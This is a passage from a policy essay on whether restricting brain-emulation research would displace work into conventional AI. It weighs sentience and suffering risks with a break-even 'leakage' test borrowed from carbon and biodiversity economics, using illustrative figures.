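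Governments pay for much of this work, usually as neuroscience. In 2023 NIH announced $150 million over five years for methods to map the wiring of whole brains, starting with the mouse. The EU's Human Brain Project, which cost about €600 million, ended the same year without producing the simulated human brain its founder had promised. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports much of the work on flies. A few small companies and non-profit groups pursue emulation more directly.

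A funder that stopped paying for "brain emulation" might cancel very few grants, because most applicants describe their work as mapping or modelling. If it defined emulation broadly enough to include mapping, it would restrict ordinary brain research too.

Companies would have little commercial reason to replace lost public money, but wealthy donors could keep a field of this size going. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so at an assumed $200,000 each, their salaries would total at most about $100 million a year. Microscopes and computers would add to that.

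### Would emulation researchers build de novo AI instead?

Some brain-mapping researchers could easily move to AI work. The software that traces neurons through millions of microscope images uses machine learning, so the people who write it already have skills that AI companies want. Specialists in preserving and imaging brain tissue would find the move harder and could more easily continue with other kinds of neuroscience, especially if the rule still allowed brain mapping.

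In a survey after the 2010 stem cell injunction, about 9 percent of scientists said they were shifting away from embryonic cells. That figure is a very rough guide to how many researchers might switch methods under rules on sentient AI. A lasting ban on emulation would probably move more people than that brief halt did, but stem cell researchers could switch more easily because they had other cells to work on.

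De novo AI is a far larger field. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. Suppose 50,000 people worldwide do AI research and progress is proportional to their number. These are simplifications, but they show the scale of the possible effect.

| Who switches | Increase in AI research effort | Extra progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent of 500 emulation researchers | 0.09% | About 8 hours' worth |
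| All 500 | 1% | Less than 4 days' worth |
| All 500, each as productive as ten AI researchers | 10% | About 5 weeks' worth |

The last row is an extreme case. AI research also depends on computing power, and the newcomers would bring little of it. An AI company that hired a few of them might otherwise have hired someone else. Public grants for neuroscience would not automatically go to AI either, since a health agency would be more likely to spend the money on other brain research.

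One of the 500 people could still have a larger effect than the average, by founding a successful company or finding a better way to train models. But so could any of the many thousands who already work in AI. The movement of staff alone therefore doesn't support the claim that a ban on emulation would greatly speed up de novo AI.

Elmore has a different reason to worry about a rule that restricts emulation but leaves new AI designs alone. She would be more confident about what an accurate brain emulation feels than about what an unfamiliar AI design feels, though she fears that small errors could cause suffering that the emulation could not express. She could accept emulation only if people also stopped experimenting with new designs until they understood what those designs would feel. How much harm a shift from emulation to new designs could cause also depends on which systems can suffer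 and how many copies people run.

### Could partial brain data improve AI?

The best argument for a larger effect is about data, because one useful discovery about the brain could improve AI everywhere. For example, research on how cats' brains process what they see influenced a design that later developed into convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition.

The US government has funded brain mapping partly in the hope of repeating that success. The map of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex came from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme on which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, spent about $100 million. IARPA wanted to use the brain's methods to improve machine learning, but the programme's main published achievements so far have been in neuroscience. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came from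 work on machine translation and did not copy a brain circuit.

Researchers in the programme also trained an artificial neural network on recordings from mice watching films. The network could predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex would respond to new films. It does not reproduce the wiring that causes this activity, so it is not an emulation. If a rule covered only emulation, a laboratory could keep improving models like this one and might eventually get much of what it wanted from an emulation.

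A ban on emulation would not necessarily send more brain data into AI. If the ban stopped brain mapping, AI developers would have less new data to learn from, and progress on brain-inspired AI might slow. If it only stopped laboratories from running emulations, they would have detailed maps that they could no longer use for their original purpose. Some would probably look for uses in AI, so this kind of ban seems more likely to encourage brain-inspired systems. Even then, AI companies could have used much of the same data without the ban, since the fly map and the MICrONS data are public.

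## How much displacement would cancel the benefit of a restriction?

A restriction stops doing good once the substitute work it causes does as much harm as the prevented work would have done. The displacement rate alone can't identify that point because it measures only how much work moves, not how harmful each substitute is or how many copies of it people run. If a rule on brain emulation moved a few researchers into de novo AI, the number of copies could matter most, since a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model at once.

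### The leakage rate

Environmental economists face a similar problem when only some countries limit carbon emissions. A steelworks may close in a country that taxes carbon while another expands in a country that doesn't. IPCC (2007), the fourth assessment by the United Nations climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the fall inside them. It cites a 2001 modelling study by Paltsev, which put the leakage rate of the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, at 10.5 percent, with a range of 5 to 15 percent.

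Leakage can happen without anyone moving. If some countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and others may burn more. In nature conservation, *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes farmers or loggers moving elsewhere from "market leakage", in which lower production in one place raises prices and other producers expand. Research can also shift to people already working elsewhere, as when Chinese stem cell specialists saw an opportunity in American reluctance.

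A carbon leakage rate above 1 means that a policy has raised global emissions. The rate needs no further adjustment because, as *Carbon leakage and international climate change law* notes, emissions have the same negative effect wherever they occur. Research projects can differ greatly in how much harm they do, so a displacement rate has to be converted into harm before it can show whether displacement has cancelled a restriction's benefit.

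### A break-even test

The following test makes that conversion. It is a simple illustration, not an established method, and it uses three quantities:

- s is the displacement rate, or substitute work caused per unit of restricted work prevented.
- r is the expected harm of one substitute system divided by the expected harm of one restricted system.
- m is the number of substitute systems that a unit of substitute work runs, divided by the number of restricted systems that a unit of restricted work would have run.

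The restriction lowers total harm only if s × r × m is less than 1. Suppose a rule prevents N restricted systems, each of which would have done harm h, and so removes N × h of harm. The substitute work runs s × m × N systems, each doing harm r × h, which adds s × r × m × N × h. The net benefit is therefore N × h × (1 − s × r × m).

The inputs in this table are invented.

| Example | s | r | m | Product | Result |
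|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute half as harmful | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% of the benefit survives |
| An equally harmful substitute, run ten times as often | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Harm rises by twice the amount removed |
| The same experiment abroad | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% of the benefit survives |
| The same experiment in a laxer laboratory | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | Harm rises by a fifth of the amount removed |
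| A nearly harmless substitute | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% of the benefit survives |

Induced pluripotent stem cells resemble the last example if the harm is destroying embryos. Making these cells destroys no embryos, so r would be close to zero, though above zero if researchers derive new embryonic lines for comparison. Even if every prevented embryo project had led to an induced-cell project, the restriction would have kept nearly all of its benefit.

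Relocation is riskier because the experiment stays the same, so r, the relative harm per experiment, starts at about 1. If half the work moves abroad, the restriction increases total harm only if the foreign laboratories do more than twice as much harm per experiment. If nearly all of it moves, as the human-monkey embryo experiments did, slightly worse conditions abroad are enough to cancel the benefit.

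Measured displacement can be high. Balmford and colleagues report that when the US government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, the annual timber harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet (a unit of sawn wood) and rose by 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America, so s was about 0.81. The policy would still have helped wildlife unless each board-foot cut elsewhere did at least 24 percent more damage than one cut in the protected forest.

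### When the destination decides the result

Two further examples from Balmford and colleagues show that the same displacement rate can give opposite results. They imagine returning 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature in Brazil and in Britain, and assume that all the lost crops are grown elsewhere. In Brazil, soy production would move mostly to countries with fewer species at risk, so the local gain would probably exceed the losses abroad. Britain would import more wheat, barley and oilseed rape, largely from countries richer in wildlife. Restoring typical British cropland might do five times as much damage to global biodiversity as it does good locally, according to a University of Cambridge summary. In terms of the test, s is 1 in both examples and r × m is about 5 for Britain, where m reflects how much land the replacement crops need.

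Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison for AI because the work is computing. Miners run specialised computers that compete for new coins and can be shipped to another country. The network issues the same number of new coins however many miners take part, so when a ban removes some miners, the rest earn more and others join. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) models what would happen if all the banned mining moved to other countries in proportion to their existing shares of mining. In this model, a ban in Canada, where electricity is relatively clean, would raise the network's emissions by about 5.6 percent, while a ban in Kazakhstan would cut them by about 7.6 percent.

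The study comes from organisations that specialise in blockchain technology, and its results depend on the assumption that all the restricted mining relocates. That assumption has some support, since much of China's mining moved to Kazakhstan after China banned it in 2021. But Ibañez and colleagues still place 15 percent of the world's mining in China after the ban, so some miners apparently stayed and broke the law. The effect on emissions also depends on where miners go. An earlier study they discuss predicted that a Chinese ban would lower emissions by 0.2 percent if miners spread out in proportion to existing shares, but raise them by 4.4 percent if they moved to the most profitable places.

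Emulation researchers do not compete for a fixed daily payment, so there is less reason to expect full displacement. But being first to emulate a brain is a little like winning such a payment, because if a law stopped the leading group, a group elsewhere could still earn the credit.

### Comparing an emulation with a trained system

For a rule on emulation, r depends on how likely each kind of system is to be sentient and how badly it would suffer. Suppose an emulation has an 80 percent chance of being sentient, a trained system has a 5 percent chance, and both would suffer equally if sentient. Then r is 0.05 divided by 0.8, or 0.0625. If the displacement rate is 0.1, displacement cancels the rule's benefit when m is 160, meaning that each unit of work that moves to trained AI runs 160 times as many systems as it would have run in emulation.

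All these inputs are invented, and changing one of them moves the result a long way.

| Chance that a trained system is sentient | r | Break-even m, if s is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00125 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 |

One reason to give emulations the higher probability is that they have a clear point of comparison in the original animal. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, this means people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A mouse emulation would then deserve the care due to a laboratory mouse. The principle is advice about caution under uncertainty, so it does not imply any particular probability.

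Trained systems are not copies of a biological brain. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg suggests that a network in which information flows only forward is presumably not conscious, because many theories of consciousness require feedback. He finds networks with feedback much harder to judge. The distinction can be unclear for language models, which process each word in a forward pass but then take their own output as input before producing the next one.

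Size is also a poor guide to r. Sandberg was concerned about CyberChild, a simulation with just 21 neurons in each brain region, because it connected many regions into something like a whole organism. He thought it was in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a far larger model built mainly to solve problems. A legislator who estimated suffering by counting neurons would rank Spaun higher.

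People may also be able to prevent suffering more easily in an emulation. The philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument helps explain why. If an engineer replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the person's behaviour and reports would stay the same. If the finished copy saw green where the person had seen red, then at some stage swapping a few parts would change the experience. The engineer could switch those parts back and forth, and the person's experience would flip between red and green without the person noticing. This seems implausible, so the copy's experiences, if it has any, are probably similar to the person's.

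If the argument is right, the makers of a human emulation could look for the same signs of distress that scientists find in human brains and keep the emulation out of the states that produce them. They could not do this with a trained system that works nothing like a brain. Suppose the monitoring removed 90 percent of an emulation's expected suffering. A ban on the monitored emulation would prevent only a tenth as much harm. As a result, r would rise from 0.0625 to 0.625, and the break-even m would fall from 160 to 16. The argument is less useful for animals, because they cannot tell anyone which brain states are unpleasant.

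### Laboratory experiments and copied software

A laboratory might run an emulation a few dozen times to answer a question, while a company that sells access to a trained model runs as many copies as its customers will pay for. In the LessWrong comments on *Ethics of brain emulation*, one person described a similar difference in animal use, arguing that feeding more people harms more animals, whereas an experiment needs to be done only once. Someone replied that research grows too, though not as much.

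When an emulation researcher joins a company that makes an AI model, m should include only the additional systems that exist because the researcher moved. Most copies of the model would have run anyway, so they should not count against the rule. The Kyoto Protocol treats leakage from a project similarly, including only changes that are "measurable and attributable" to it, according to InforMEA's *Leakage*, an entry in a United Nations glossary.

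Suppose, for example, that a ban stops 500 researchers who would have run 1,000 emulations a year, and 50 of them join a field of 50,000 AI researchers, increasing it by 0.1 percent. If AI companies run 10 million copies of their models, and that number grows in proportion to research effort, the ban adds 10,000 copies. The 50 researchers who moved would have run 100 emulations, so m is 10,000 divided by 100, or 100, and the ban passes the test with the earlier values of s and r. It would fail if the companies ran more than 16 million copies.

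The assumption about growth probably makes the ban look worse than it would be. Customer demand and chip supply limit how many copies a company runs, and 50 more researchers wouldn't change either very much unless one of them made models much cheaper to run.

The restricted system can be copied as well. A working human emulation might be able to do paid work, and a company could then run it as widely as a language model. A ban that prevented the first such emulation might also prevent millions of copies, so m could be far below 1. According to BioEdge, Sandberg also foresaw that if it is wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, laboratories might have to keep a growing number of incurable "patients" running. Preventing one of these would prevent years of possible suffering, so a count of systems should also account for how long and how fast each one runs. A program that goes through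 a year of experience in a day may suffer as much that day as a slower one does in a year.

Some emulation research might also move back to live animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes an emulated animal as potentially the ideal laboratory animal. Suppose a ban kept researchers using real mice, and that a mouse is certain to be sentient while its emulation has an 80 percent chance of being so. Then r would be 1.25, and if one mouse replaced each emulation, the ban would increase suffering once s exceeded 0.8. But a laboratory could repeat a painful experiment on an emulation thousands of times at little cost, and could not afford as many mice, so the ban might reduce suffering even if every project went back to animals.

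### What the test leaves out

The IPCC warns that the leakage rate is a simple indicator that misses some effects, such as changes in the pattern of global emissions. The break-even test has the same weakness.

The test does not account for delay. A rule that postpones a thousand suffering emulations by five years prevents none of them in the long run, but the extra time may allow scientists to learn how to build emulations that do not suffer. Delay may also harm patients by making them wait longer for treatments that depend on the research. The test leaves out both this harm and the benefits lost when researchers give up a project. A restriction can therefore score well simply because it stopped valuable work that nobody could replace.

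A restriction can do more good than the test predicts if it leads to better methods that spread beyond the restricted field. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry from a United Nations forest programme, notes that leakage can be positive if people outside a project adopt its good practices. A rule on emulation might lead to a reliable way of detecting distress, which AI companies could then use on systems the rule does not cover. Including the resulting reduction in harm in the test could make the product negative.

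The value of r reflects only part of the effect of lost oversight. If a laboratory abroad treats its systems worse, r rises. But when work moves into secrecy, regulators also lose information they need to improve the rule, even if the systems are no worse off at first.

Some moral objections do not concern total harm. President Bush did not want taxpayers to support the destruction of embryos, and his objection would have applied even if private laboratories had destroyed more of them. Similarly, someone who thinks a government should never fund or license the creation of a suffering mind might accept a rule that fails the test.

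The hardest problem is that nobody knows r. Suppose a rule prevents 100 emulations but leads to 10,000 additional trained systems, and that either all the trained systems are sentient or none are. With the earlier probabilities, the rule prevents the suffering of 80 emulations on average. It also has a 5 percent chance of causing 10,000 trained systems to suffer, an average of 500. The rule would probably help, because there is a 95 percent chance that the trained systems feel nothing, but it would still increase expected suffering. If the chance of sentience were 0.5 percent, the average would be 50 and the rule would reduce expected suffering. No experiment can currently distinguish between those two probabilities.

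In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg responds to such uncertainty by advising people to seek more information, hedge and avoid actions they might later regret. Balmford and colleagues also distrust precise estimates of leakage and would focus mostly on reducing it. They suggest raising crop yields near a protected area so that farmers have less reason to clear land elsewhere, and steering any production that moves towards places where it does less damage. A funder that ended emulation grants could similarly let researchers spend the remaining money on brain mapping or simple models of isolated circuits. More of them might then stay in neuroscience, and fewer would have a reason to build systems whose capacity to suffer nobody can judge.
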